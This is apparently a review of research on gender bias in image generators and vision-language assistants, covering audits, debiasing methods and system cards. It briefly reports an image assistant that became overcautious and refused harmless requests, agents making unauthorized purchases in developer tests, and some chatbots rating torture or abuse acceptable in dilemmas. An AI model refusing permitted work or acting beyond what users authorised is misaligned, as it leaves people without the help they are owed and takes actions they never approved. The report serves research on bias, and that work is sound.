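The labels are a weak point because Gupta and Brown ran DeepFace in a mode that returns a label even when it finds no clear face. One of them checked only 50 pictures by hand and agreed with 48 of the labels. If DeepFace labels masked or distant figures as men too often, the reported shares of men are somewhat too high. This error could hardly explain a 95% share, but it could matter for jobs where the share is near 50%.

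They also report that newer versions are more sensitive to wording. The share of men drawn for a job typically varied by 9.6 percentage points between wordings in SD 1.5 and by 13.3 in SD 3 Medium. With only 20 pictures per wording, chance alone could produce a spread of about 11 points for a job split evenly between women and men, and less for a job drawn mostly as one gender. Part of the increase may therefore come from SD 3 Medium drawing some jobs more evenly.

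The paper tested GPT-image-1, a commercial generator from OpenAI, with one prompt wording and 20 pictures for each of five jobs. Men made up 80% of programmers, 100% of construction workers, 70% of firefighters, 65% of cleaners and 35% of nurses. Most of these figures have a margin of error of around 20 points. The five jobs average 70%, but the paper reports an overall share of 68.5%, which is impossible with 100 pictures. The four Stable Diffusion versions averaged about 84% men on the same jobs. Gupta and Brown call the difference small based on Cramér's V, a statistic that shrinks when one sample is much smaller than the other. A difference of 14 points would be noticeable in use, but the sample is too small to show how GPT-image-1 treats any one job.

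### Thirteen models, the same 75 requests

Commercial generators from the same period differ from one another more than the versions of Stable Diffusion do. In July 2025, *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) gave 13 models the same 75 requests, 25 each for male-dominated jobs, female-dominated jobs and jobs with no strong gender association. Each model drew one picture per request. An automatic judge decided whether the person was a man, and a human rater agreed on 135 of 140 pictures. Contreras works for Aymara, which makes the testing tool.

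These are the shares of men for five of the models and for all 13 together:

| Model | Male-dominated jobs | Neutral jobs | Female-dominated jobs | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recraft V3 | 100% | 96% | 24% | 73% |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 96% | 88% | 16% | 67% |
| Imagen 4 (Google) | 96% | 44% | 16% | 52% |
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 64% | 44% | 38% | 49% |
| Gen-4 (Runway) | 96% | 40% | 4% | 47% |
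| All 13 models | 93% | 68% | 23% | 61% |
| US workforce | 81% | 50% | 17% | 49% |

An overall share can mislead. Gen-4 drew almost equal numbers of women and men, but it followed the stereotype in 48 of 50 pictures of gendered jobs. GPT Image 1 is among the worst models in this test, although it looked better than Stable Diffusion in Gupta and Brown's comparison. The two findings are compatible because the tests compared it with different models and used different jobs.

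Contreras concludes that the models exaggerate real imbalances in both directions. The averages support this only for male-dominated jobs, where the share of men drawn was 12 percentage points higher than their share of the workforce. For female-dominated jobs, the paper reports that the models drew too few men, but they drew 23% men compared with 17% in the workforce, so the paper appears to have the sign reversed. Together, the averages suggest a general tilt toward men on top of the usual stereotypes.

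Nova Canvas was the only model without a significant difference between male- and female-dominated jobs. With 25 pictures for each kind of job, though, its 26-point gap has a 95% interval from about zero to 54. It may well stereotype less than its competitors, but the test can't rule out that it stereotypes. Contreras suspects that a model like this produces balanced pictures because its requests are rewritten or its output is filtered. If so, the balance would be little evidence that the generators themselves have improved.

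### Mowing the lawn and doing the laundry

Most of this research concerns jobs, which turn out to be an extreme case. Girrbach and colleagues tested five open generators from the Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux families on 3,217 gender-neutral requests about activities, places, objects and occupations. They made 200 pictures per request with each model and kept about 2.3 million. They discarded pictures that showed nobody whose gender was clear or showed women and men together, so the study provides little evidence about families or mixed-gender offices.

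Pictures of most occupations showed almost only men, but the shares for activities were more evenly spread. Women appeared in 88% of pictures of baby care, 68% of laundry and 66% of washing dishes, but in 3% of mowing and 9% of gaming. Women's share was 34% for general work and 24% for activities involving money. Pictures of places leaned more heavily toward men, with schools and childcare among the few exceptions.

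The larger models were not noticeably less biased than the smaller ones, so scale alone seems unlikely to solve the problem. However, the study compares models of similar age rather than successive generations.

### The same job, a different pose

Users can correct a skew in who appears by asking for "a woman working as an engineer", but the generator may still depict women and men differently. In *Strike a POSE Auditing and Undoing Gender Depiction Bias in Text-to-Image Generation*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested this with four open generators and 20 occupations. For each occupation, they requested 50 pairs of pictures, each with one of a man and one of a woman. Both pictures in a pair started from the same random noise, and the requests differed only in the gender word.

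The difficulty is that a model used to describe the pictures may have stereotypes of its own. It might call a man with a clipboard "supervising" and a woman with one "posing". The researchers therefore used "blind" descriptions:

1. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash described each picture under eight headings, such as activity, gaze and objects. Its instructions were to write "the person", report only what was visible and never infer gender, age, competence or status.
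2. The researchers removed any remaining gendered words and grouped similar phrases into 533 to 599 visual concepts per generator, such as "holding a tool".
3. They fixed this list before comparing women with men, so they couldn't choose concepts because these showed a gap.
4. Gemini then answered yes or no for every concept in every picture. Hair length, facial hair and makeup did not count toward the bias, because they are part of what the user requested.

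This keeps gender out of the written description, but the picture still shows Gemini the person's gender, so it could more readily label a man's raised hand "work" than a woman's. The stronger safeguard is a check against two tools that measure positions in the picture, an object detector and a program that locates wrists. They agreed with Gemini in 81% of pictures on whether the person was holding something. Claude Sonnet 5.5, used as a second judge on one generator's pictures, found every main gap in the same direction. Women were 6 points less likely than men to be performing a task by Gemini's count, and 19 points less likely by Claude's. The direction of the gaps is therefore well supported, but their size depends heavily on the judge, and no human annotators took part.

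All four generators more often showed men working, looking down at the task and holding the tools of the job, and women posing, smiling or facing the camera in a portrait. The women also looked younger than the men in 79 of the 80 combinations of job and generator, by an average of 1.8 to 9.1 years depending on the generator. An automatic classifier estimated these ages, and it might be biased towards younger ages for women's faces.

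To separate the effect of the job from that of gender alone, the researchers subtracted the gap in pictures requested without any occupation:

$$\text{gap due to the job} = \text{gap with the job} - \text{gap without it}.$$

The gaps in posing and working appeared only when the request named a job. This is partly trivial for these two concepts because, as the researchers note, a person in a plain portrait has no task to perform. A more informative finding is that the overall gap in pose, activity and objects tended to be wider for jobs with fewer women, a pattern that was statistically significant in three of the four generators.

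This study found no evidence that newer generators are fairer. The researchers measured the gap in pose, activity and objects as the average difference within a pair, divided by how much that difference typically varies across pairs. The result was 0.42 for SD 2.0 and 0.61 for the newer SD 3.5. If the differences follow a bell curve, the woman's picture is the more stereotypically feminine one in about 66% of pairs for SD 2.0 and 73% for SD 3.5. SD 3.5 may simply draw more consistent scenes, which would raise its score even if the average difference were the same.

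Diffusion models settle the layout of a picture early. In these generators, most of the layout difference between the man's picture and the woman's emerged in the first 11% to 25% of the steps. To reduce the gap, the researchers averaged the predictions for "man" and "woman" during the early steps, then followed the actual request. This removed 58% to 72% of the gap due to the job and kept the requested gender in at least 95% of pictures. Part of the improvement came from showing men at work 2 to 6 points less often. Most of the age gap remained.

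### Gemini's false history

Attempts to correct bias can also introduce errors. In February 2024, Google paused its assistant Gemini's ability to draw people after users asked for historical scenes and received images such as Black and Asian soldiers in German Second World War uniforms and a woman as pope. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests. Google began to restore the feature in August 2024 with a newer generator, Imagen 3.

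The controversy was mainly about race, but models can make the same mistake with gender. Adding variety corrects a bias when the prompt is "a doctor" but contradicts the request when it is "the founding fathers."

OpenAI tested for both problems when it added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025. When history or the wording of a request determined who should appear, the pictures matched expectations 97% of the time, up from 92% for DALL·E 3. On open requests for a single person, such as "a doctor", the share of men fell from 86% with DALL·E 3 to 79% with GPT-4o. For groups, it fell from 61% to 56%. The 86% for DALL·E 3 is surprising, since people in its early trial pictures had been mostly female. Users in that trial presumably chose what to draw, so the difference may depend more on the requests than on the generator.

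OpenAI puts more weight on variety than on the overall share of men. It generated 20 pictures for each request and measured the share of requests that produced more than one gender. For requests to draw one person, this share rose from 35% with DALL·E 3 to 46% with GPT-4o, so more than half still produced 20 people of the same gender. A second measure, entropy, is 0 when everyone has the same gender and 1 for an even split. It rose from a very low 0.17 to 0.27, which is roughly the score of a request that produces 19 men and one woman.

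OpenAI's system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and Images 2.5, from April and September 2026, report detailed safety results but give no figures on gender. OpenAI has therefore not updated its 2025 comparison for its current generator, and outside tests of who gets drawn do not cover that generator either.

### Three targets for one occupation

Whether a change counts as progress also depends on the target. The target could be equal numbers of women and men in every job, the proportions in the real workforce, or variety unless the user specifies otherwise. Variety allows any mix as long as repeated requests don't always produce the same kind of person.

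Programmers are a convenient example because 78% of them in the United States are men. The table shows scores for three of the generators that Gupta and Brown tested. The last row gives the estimated chance that 20 pictures include both genders, $1 - p^{20} - (1-p)^{20}$, where $p$ is the share of men.

| | GPT-image-1 | SDXL | SD 3 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men among the programmers drawn | 80% | 97% | 100% |
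| Distance from equal shares | 30 points | 47 points | 50 points |
| Distance from the US workforce | 2 points | 19 points | 22 points |
| Chance of both genders in 20 pictures | 99% | 46% | near 0% |

GPT-image-1 does best on all three, but it could be called badly skewed, almost exactly accurate or suitably varied. Its 80% comes from 16 of 20 pictures, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

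Equal shares suit a textbook publisher who wants children to imagine themselves in any job, but they give a false impression of who does the work today. Workforce shares avoid that, but they reproduce the effects of past barriers and differ between countries. Variety is the easiest target to combine with a user's wishes and with historical facts, but it is also the weakest, since a model can meet it with one woman in 20 pictures. Few users will ask for 20 pictures, and if 80% of a model's pictures show men, a user who asks for four will see only men about 41% of the time.

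In 2022, OpenAI announced that it aimed to reflect the world's population, which means roughly equal shares of men and women, even among firefighters. By 2025, it said its figures did not imply a single correct balance. It wanted the model to reflect a relevant range of people, follow any details the user gave, and eventually adapt to the user's location. This is closest to the third target, but adapting to location could bring it nearer to the second.

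The choice of target can reverse which job a generator seems to draw more fairly. Women made up 65% of the nurses GPT-image-1 drew, which is 15 points from an even split and 22 points from their share of US nurses. Its nurses are closer to an even split than its programmers are, but its programmers are much closer to the US workforce.

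## Can the bias be trained out, and at what cost?

Developers can considerably shrink the measured gap between women and men, either by training the model further or by changing how a finished model computes its answers. It is harder to do this without damaging the model, or to make the improvement hold outside the test.

### Five methods on five models

After measuring bias in 22 open models, the researchers behind *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* tried to reduce it in five of them. They trained on half of the traits, skills and occupations and tested on the other half, with different wordings and different pictures from the same collections. They compared five methods:

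- Prompt instructions add a sentence that tells the model not to judge anyone by characteristics like gender, race or age. The model itself stays the same.
- Prompt tuning inserts 20 learned vectors near the start of the prompt. They take the place of words but correspond to no actual words.
- Pruning deletes parts of the language model. The researchers estimated how much each parameter mattered for bias and for general performance, then first removed the parts that mattered most for bias relative to performance.
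- Full fine-tuning adjusts all the parameters in the language model's layers.
- Low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, freezes those parameters and trains small add-on matrices that developers can switch off. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, the add-on in this study would have about 1 million trainable numbers instead of 17 million.

### A loss that teaches even odds

All the methods except prompt instructions rely on the same loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

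$$\mathcal{L} = |p(\text{yes}) - 0.5| + |p(\text{no}) - 0.5|.$$

The loss is zero only when "yes" and "no" each have a probability of 50%, which leaves no probability for "unsure". A model that is certain a stranger is arrogant and a model that is certain it can't tell both have a loss of 1, so the training penalizes justified abstention as heavily as a baseless judgment.

The researchers had practical reasons for this choice. The models often gave "unsure" a low probability to begin with, and a loss that only lowered the probabilities of "yes" and "no" might have taught them to stop following the prompt. But *DeepBias* (2026), a newer test, counts abstention as the only correct answer when a picture holds no evidence. By that standard, a model that picks "yes" or "no" at random is wrong every time, even though it treats women and men equally.

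In the published examples, the tuned model spread its probability almost evenly over all three options. The researchers suspect this happened because they shuffled the options. "Yes" could be A, B or C, so the model learned to make the letters about equally likely, whatever they stood for. This lowers the measured bias but teaches the model little about when to withhold judgment, and the same tendency could lower its scores on any multiple-choice test.

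### Lower bias, lower scores

The table shows averages over the five models. The bias columns give the share of test items with a significant gap between women and men, and the other columns give the relative change on three general tests of image understanding.

| Method | Biased traits | Biased skills | Biased occupations | MMBench | MME | Seed-Bench-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 48% | 56% | – | – | – |
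| Prompt instructions | 80% | 40% | 41% | −11% | −3% | −4% |
| Prompt tuning | 14% | 2% | 15% | −59% | −57% | −22% |
| Pruning (10% removed) | 54% | 40% | 33% | −35% | −17% | −19% |
| Full fine-tuning | 38% | 18% | 29% | −24% | −17% | −14% |
| Low-rank fine-tuning | 56% | 22% | 38% | −10% | −14% | −5% |

The researchers recommend fine-tuning as the best compromise, although full fine-tuning lowered the average MMBench score from 60% to 45%. Prompt instructions lowered MME scores much less than fine-tuning did, but they lowered MMBench scores slightly more than low-rank tuning did. They also left more traits and skills biased than fine-tuning did, while the two methods were nearly equal for occupations.

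Prompt tuning has the best bias scores, but they should not be read alone. It lowered the MMBench score from 60% to 24%, so the model may simply have become worse at answering questions. Pruning also lowered performance, and its effect on bias was erratic. Removing 20% of the language model left more bias than removing 10%, and removing half cut the MMBench score by 92% but still left 31% of occupations biased.

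Fine-tuning made LLaVA-1.5-13B more biased, which the averages also don't show. Full fine-tuning increased its bias more than low-rank fine-tuning did. This model was the least biased of the five before tuning, so the researchers suggest that the training was too aggressive for it. The way they count bias may also have contributed, because if tuning makes a model's answers vary less between pictures, a smaller gap is enough to pass the significance test. InternVL2-8B, the strongest and most biased of the five, improved the most, with almost no biased skills or occupations left.

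A developer may not need to accept the full cost. Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *DSO*, built a method with adjustable strength. They showed models a man and a woman with the same occupation and asked, for example, who the doctor was. Reinforcement learning then found changes to the models' internal activations that made the two choices more equal. Their bias measure is the difference between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped choices, averaged over occupations without regard to direction. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

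| Strength | Bias | Accuracy when only one person fits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 96.5% |
| 0.2 | 15.4% | 95.7% |
| 1.0 | 8.7% | 80.0% |

Training removed the first 10 points of bias while lowering accuracy by less than 1 point, but removing the next 7 lowered it by almost 16. The training also teaches the model to choose either person with equal probability, even when both are doctors and the best answer is to say so. Prompt instructions barely changed the bias in four of the five models and raised it from 30% to 39% in the fifth, Llama 3.2 11B.

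### Answering for a man and a woman at once

Counterfactual ensemble decoding leaves the model's parameters alone and acts while the model writes its answer. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding*, published the method in August. It works in four steps:

1. The researchers give the model 1,000 pictures of each gender and train a simple classifier on the resulting vectors at each layer of the vision encoder and connector. The classifier yields a direction that separates women from men.
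2. When a user submits a picture, the method shifts its vectors along this direction, away from the gender that the classifier detects. The result stands for the same scene with a person of the other gender, and nobody has to edit the picture.
3. The language model processes both versions. For each new token, the method compares their predictions at several middle and late layers and selects the layer where they differ most.
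4. It blends the two predictions from that layer, chooses the next token and skips the remaining layers. A token qualifies only if its probability for the original picture is at least a tenth of the likeliest token's.

The blend gives more weight to whichever version is more certain about a token. But at the default setting, the formula keeps both weights between 41% and 59%, so the result is close to a plain average of the two versions' scores. Suppose a model gives "surgeon" a probability of 80% when the picture shows a man and 60% when it shows a woman, with "nurse" as the only alternative. Averaging the log-odds gives about 71%. If the shift in step 2 works perfectly, the gap disappears because the woman's picture leads to the same pair of predictions and so the same 71%.

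The shift is imperfect in practice, but the results are good. The researchers used the ten most biased pairs of occupations in GenderBias-VL, where the correct job is known:

| | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen3-VL | InternVL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias, before and after | 23.2 → 7.9 | 15.7 → 4.1 | 16.2 → 9.1 |
| Accuracy on the same questions | 68.5% → 68.9% | 77.7% → 76.0% | 76.1% → 78.8% |
| MMBench | 62.9% → 62.5% | 83.9% → 81.7% | 82.6% → 82.4% |

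Another method has the model explain which options rest on biased assumptions before it answers. This also reduced the bias, but it lowered LLaVA-1.5's MMBench score from 63% to 49%.

The score ignores the direction of a gap, so it can hide overcorrection. In one published example, the original model gave "legal secretary" a probability of 94% for one version of a picture and 77% for the version with the other gender. After the intervention, the figures were 76% and 82%. The gap shrank from 16 points to 7 but reversed direction.

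The researchers also had the models describe 700 photographs freely, and the difference in stereotyped words between women and men fell by 38% on average. But the method may make descriptions less accurate, which a count of stereotyped words wouldn't show. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 originally called a female chief executive "attractive" and described her as wearing a brown jacket and a white shirt. With the new method, it dropped "attractive" but described her clothes as a "pink and white outfit". At least one description of the clothes must be wrong, and blending in a prediction for a different person could plausibly introduce such errors.

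The method made LLaVA-1.5 about 42% slower. It also requires access to the model's internals, so a company could add it to its own assistant but an outside customer could not.

### Removing gender only where the picture hides it

Equal treatment is the wrong goal for some captions. If a photograph clearly shows a woman, "a woman" is a useful description, especially for someone who can't see the picture. In *BioPro*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to remove gender only from captions of pictures where the person's gender is unclear.

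They took 5,000 pairs of generated pictures that differ mainly in the person's gender and subtracted one model representation from the other in each pair. From these differences they extracted the main directions of variation, the columns of a matrix $U$. To remove gender from a representation $h$, the method subtracts the part that lies along those directions:

$$h' = h - UU^{\top}h.$$

If the first coordinate alone represented gender, the method would change a vector (3, 4) to (0, 4). Pictures in which a person's gender is visible tend to have a larger gender component, so the method leaves a picture's vector unchanged when this component exceeds a threshold. Lin and colleagues tested the method on photographs from COCO, reserving half to set the threshold. The table shows how often captions contained a gendered word.

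| | LLaVA-1.5, ambiguous | LLaVA-1.5, clear | LLaVA-NeXT, ambiguous | LLaVA-NeXT, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36% | 80% | 16% | 73% |
| BioPro | 23% | 69% | 12% | 64% |
| BioPro without the threshold | 20% | 62% | 11% | 56% |
| Stronger prompt instruction | 16% | 55% | 7% | 39% |

The threshold helps, but the method is far from selective. Clear pictures outnumber ambiguous ones about three to one in this collection, and the percentages for LLaVA-1.5 imply that about 620 clear pictures lost a gendered word, compared with about 225 ambiguous ones. For LLaVA-NeXT, even the share of pictures with a gendered word fell by more percentage points among clear pictures than among ambiguous ones.

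Whether this is a good tradeoff depends on how serious each kind of error is. Calling a woman "a person" is vague but true, which may be better than wrongly calling a skier "a man" when clothing hides the skier's gender. A developer who mainly wants to prevent false guesses might prefer the simple prompt instruction, which removed more of them. The measure also counts any gendered word, so a caption that called a woman a man would still count as keeping her gender.

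Removing bias from an image generator requires an extra step, because the generator usually has to give a person some apparent gender. Lin and colleagues measured the share of pictures showing the more common gender, averaged over ten occupations. For the generator FLUX.1-dev, the share was 93%, and removing gender from the representation of the request only lowered it to 92%. Adding a correction that shifts requests toward the underrepresented gender lowered it to 68%. When a request named a gender, the picture still matched it 99.8% of the time. The correction requires knowing which gender the generator draws more often for each occupation.

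### Do the gains carry over?

*Social Debiasing for Fair Multi-modal LLMs* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct test. It fine-tuned models to name the occupations of people in SocialCounterfactuals, then tested them on two other datasets. FairFace has real faces but uses the same occupations. CMSC has generated pictures and asks about other concepts, such as personality and education.

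One study compared ordinary fine-tuning with a version that gives more weight to examples the model tends to overlook, such as male nurses. The table converts the study's scores for LLaVA-7B into the percentage of its fair share that the most underrepresented group typically received. The groups cover gender, race and age together.

| Test pictures | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Reweighted fine-tuning |
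|---|---|---|---|
| SocialCounterfactuals | 13% | 76% | 84% |
| FairFace | 6% | 17% | 42% |
| CMSC | 20% | 20% | 22% |

By this measure, the gains carried over partly to new pictures but hardly at all to new questions. The results look better for overrepresentation. On CMSC, the most favored group's share fell from 4.4 times the fair level to 2.1 times. Transfer can also increase bias, as when ordinary fine-tuning left Qwen-VL's most underrepresented group on FairFace slightly worse off.

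The reweighted training changed scores on three general tests by at most 1.5 points, far less than in the five-model comparison. One likely reason is that it trained the models to give correct answers rather than even odds. It also used much smaller training steps.

There is some evidence that counterfactual ensemble decoding transfers across picture collections, because its gender directions came from different collections than the tests. Xiao and colleagues tuned the strength of the shift on a tenth of each test set. But for LLaVA-1.5, a poorly chosen strength added less than 3 points of bias, so this tuning explains little of the drop in bias from 23 to 8.

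A method may also fail on a different model. *ViD* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reran six earlier methods on three older models. One method cut InstructBLIP's accuracy on a yes-or-no test about objects in pictures from 82% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Another did the same to Shikra. Incompatible output formats may explain part of these drops, but a developer who installed either method would face the same problem.

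Evidence from text models is another reason for caution about whether reduced bias carries over to new questions. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that techniques aimed at racial bias lowered a combined score for fairness and language quality by 1.7 points on race and by 3.2 on professions. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examined the models that score answers during training. Of the five it studied in depth, the one that appeared least biased on one set of questions had the strongest gender stereotypes on another.

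None of these studies used pictures and requests from an assistant's actual users. The free descriptions in the August study come closest, and their average reduction was 38%, compared with 61% on multiple-choice questions about occupations. The two percentages measure different things, but a smaller effect in free text would be consistent with Bouchouchi and colleagues' finding that text models' bedtime stories were no less biased after training. For prompts that include example pictures, which are common, Xiang and colleagues reduced gender bias without any training. They replaced the real example pictures with generated ones and kept the captions, and the model's new captions were no worse.

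## What does an audit score say about an assistant in use?

An audit score shows how one version of a model answered one set of questions about one set of pictures. Most people instead use a product that adds instructions, filters and stored information about the user to the model. The difference between the audited model and the product is especially large for pictures, because most picture audits tested small open models that researchers could run themselves.

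### What a product adds to the model

A system prompt, the text a company places before every conversation, can affect how an assistant responds. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) reports that in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time without a system prompt and 94% of the time on claude.ai, where the default prompt applies. There was no such improvement in long conversations about elections, where the figures were 90% and 88%.

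Anthropic found that when users shared photographs of their bodies, its new model was more willing than its predecessor to comment on their health based on their shape or size. The default system prompt reduced this behavior. An audit run without that prompt would overstate how often claude.ai users see such comments, but it might be accurate for another company's app that had no such instruction. Anthropic doesn't report whether women and men received these comments equally often.

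Companies can also rewrite a prompt without changing the model. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had added guidelines to Claude's prompt, such as avoiding unsolicited political opinions. The same instruction can affect two models very differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a policy on when an agent should ask for the user's approval. The policy cut unintended outcomes, such as unauthorized purchases, from 18.8% to 8.0% of tests for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. So no fixed correction can convert a model's score into a score for a product that uses it.

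Filters and account information add further differences. OpenAI ran many of its safety tests without the safeguards in its products. It also applies stricter rules on sexual content to users it believes are under 18, so two people can send the same request and get different answers. Memory could matter too, because earlier conversations may reveal a user's gender. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (Bolzoni and Capraro, 2026) cites work by Kumar and colleagues in which small, irrelevant changes to a prompt weakened or removed the link between models' answers and gender stereotypes.

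Updates can make a score obsolete without anyone noticing. OpenAI cautions that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions and differ from the figures it published at launch. When Bolzoni and Capraro tested Microsoft Copilot, its output identified the model only as one from the GPT-5 family, so nobody can repeat their test on a version known to be the same.

Users' questions also differ from auditors' questions. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026), an October audit of negotiation advice from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, uses both kinds. The researchers first sent 6,000 open-ended queries modeled on real use of negotiation-coaching tools, in which the user stated their gender. They then sent 80,000 queries that used a standardized ranking task and hinted at gender only through a name. The open-ended queries are closer to what users would experience,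 while the ranking task makes models easier to compare. A picture audit could combine the two.

Outsiders can do much of this work. *Same violence, different answer* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to coercive control, cites Mökander and colleagues, who argue that people outside the developer should conduct audits and can often do so with limited access. Limited access is enough to find a difference in how an assistant treats women and men, even if it doesn't reveal the cause.

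### Ten assistants, mostly as users see them

Bolzoni and Capraro came closer than most researchers to testing products. In May, June and July 2026 they tested ten assistants from nine companies, using the ordinary website or app for all but Mistral Small 4, which they tested through its programming interface. They tested only text, so their results don't directly apply to pictures. They opened a temporary chat for every question, which kept the products' memory out of the test.

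In the first experiment, the assistants read phrases written in the style of a young child, for example about a favorite doll or a Superman figure, and imagined the writer's name, age and gender. In the second, they rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) whether it was acceptable to abuse or torture a woman or a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The table shows how often the imagined writer went against the stereotype, with non-binary writers counted as half, and the average ratings for abuse.

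| Assistant | Feminine phrase, boy imagined | Masculine phrase, girl imagined | Abusing a woman | Abusing a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 16% | 20% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8% | 9% | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 28% | 1.5 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% | 1% | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 16% | 39% | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 9% | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 16% | 14% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
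| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 32% | 4% | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.6 | 25% | 0% | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12% | 12% | 4.8 | 5.1 |

All the assistants except Llama and Copilot, eight of the ten, showed a significant difference in at least one experiment. When given phrases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral attributed masculine phrases to girls more often than feminine phrases to boys, while Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen did the opposite. Claude Sonnet's result was no longer significant when the researchers left out three pairs of phrases that stated the writer's gender.

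The direction of bias in the dilemmas was much more consistent than the paper's title suggests. Seven assistants rated abuse or torture of a man as significantly more acceptable than the same treatment of a woman, and none showed the reverse. The gap ranged from 6 points for Qwen on abuse to about a quarter of a point for Claude Fable 5, yet each counts as one biased assistant in the total of eight.

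A model can have equal figures and still give worrying answers. GPT-5.5 followed the stereotype about 90% of the time for both kinds of phrase, which counts as no difference because the test measures asymmetry, not stereotyping. In the dilemmas, DeepSeek strongly agreed with violence against both women and men, so its figures were also equal.

The researchers also used a single sentence for each dilemma and sent it 50 times, so their results have the same weakness as Balestri's repeated requests. Refusals also complicate the averages. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer about abusing a woman in 16 of 50 tries, while neither it nor Gemini ever declined a question about a man.

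Such results can quickly become outdated. In an earlier study by Fulgu and Capraro, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o attributed masculine phrases to girls far more often than feminine phrases to boys. GPT-5.5 no longer does this with the same phrases. The 2026 results support testing each assistant separately and repeating the test, but they can't show a buyer which assistant is fairest with photographs.

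### What developers report about pictures

Developers have access to the full product, so their system cards would be a natural place to report how it treats women and men in pictures, but the cards contain little on this.

The section on picture input in OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra covers only whether the model responds safely to forbidden requests that combine text and images. It does not compare women and men. OpenAI's July card for GPT-5.6 listed a "First-Person Fairness Evaluation", which OpenAI developed to test whether answers change with the gender that a user's name suggests. That test therefore concerns the user, not a person in a picture.

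Anthropic's September card lists three tests under bias and integrity: political even-handedness, election integrity and BBQ, the collection of short stories that Merzlyakova and colleagues used. None of them compares women and men in pictures. On BBQ, Mythos 5.1 correctly answered "unknown" to 100% of the ambiguous questions. That is a good result, but Anthropic ran the test without the system prompt and combined gender with attributes such as age and race in one score. "Unknown" was also always an available answer, which is not the case when a user asks for a story.

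These results already describe an older model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor on November 9, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed its separate system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro included a score for image-to-text safety, which concerns violations of content policy, not differences between women and men. That card predates Google's current models, so it doesn't show what Google tests now.

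### Describing people to blind users

A blind user who asks an assistant about a photograph usually can't check the answer. If the assistant calls a woman "he", the user may repeat the mistake when greeting her. If it says only "a person", the user may not know which colleague is in the picture.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that models can guess a person's gender when a picture doesn't show it and leave it out when it is clear. In Marin-Llobet and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-1.6 sometimes called workers men although their gender was hidden. Lin and colleagues' method for preventing such guesses also removed gendered words from captions of people whose gender was clear. Both studies tested open models on collected pictures, so neither shows how often blind users of a current product encounter these errors.

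An average error rate also hides who bears the errors. Suppose that 5% of the people in a user's photographs have an ambiguous appearance, and that the assistant misgenders 30% of them but only 0.5% of everyone else. The overall error rate is

$$0.05 \times 0.30 + 0.95 \times 0.005 \approx 2.0\%.$$

An assistant that is right 98% of the time sounds reliable, but about three quarters of its mistakes fall on one person in twenty.

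### Should an assistant name gender at all?

One reason to say "a person" is that a picture doesn't show how someone identifies. A wrong guess can humiliate the person described, and as the example shows, the same people would be misdescribed repeatedly. In many tasks, a gendered word also adds nothing. Google acted on this view in 2020, when it removed labels such as "man" and "woman" from its Cloud Vision service and used "person" instead.

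People who want assistants to name gender reply that sighted people see apparent gender at a glance, and that withholding it gives blind users a less complete description of the same picture. They can also point out that listeners may assume a gender even when the description is neutral. Most of the students in Brielmann and colleagues' study saw ambiguous figures as men. If listeners make the same assumption, an assistant that describes a woman in a helmet as "a firefighter" may leave them imagining a man. Naming her gender would correct the stereotype.

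The reply is convincing for descriptions, as long as the assistant separates appearance from identity. It could say "a firefighter who appears to be a woman" when the cues are clear, and otherwise describe hair and clothing. It should use any name and pronouns that the user or a caption has supplied. A setting would let users choose how much the assistant says about people's appearance.

The argument doesn't apply to hiring or moderation. A recruiter doesn't need an assistant to name an applicant's gender, and a rule about nudity shouldn't depend on gender. But leaving out gendered words doesn't stop the model from responding to a person's face, so an employer or platform still has to compare outcomes by gender.

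### Screening applicants with photographs

A biased score harms an applicant only if it changes a decision. The employer has to give the assistant a photograph, the photograph has to affect the rating, and the rating has to affect who gets an interview. Picture audits mostly test whether the photograph affects the rating.

The most relevant evidence on pictures comes from the January 2026 tests by Chen and colleagues. The models usually favored men when comparing two people's likely incomes, but showed no clear gender gap in salary when also given a job title and a biography. An employer who asks an assistant to compare photographs therefore probably risks more bias than one who asks about qualifications.

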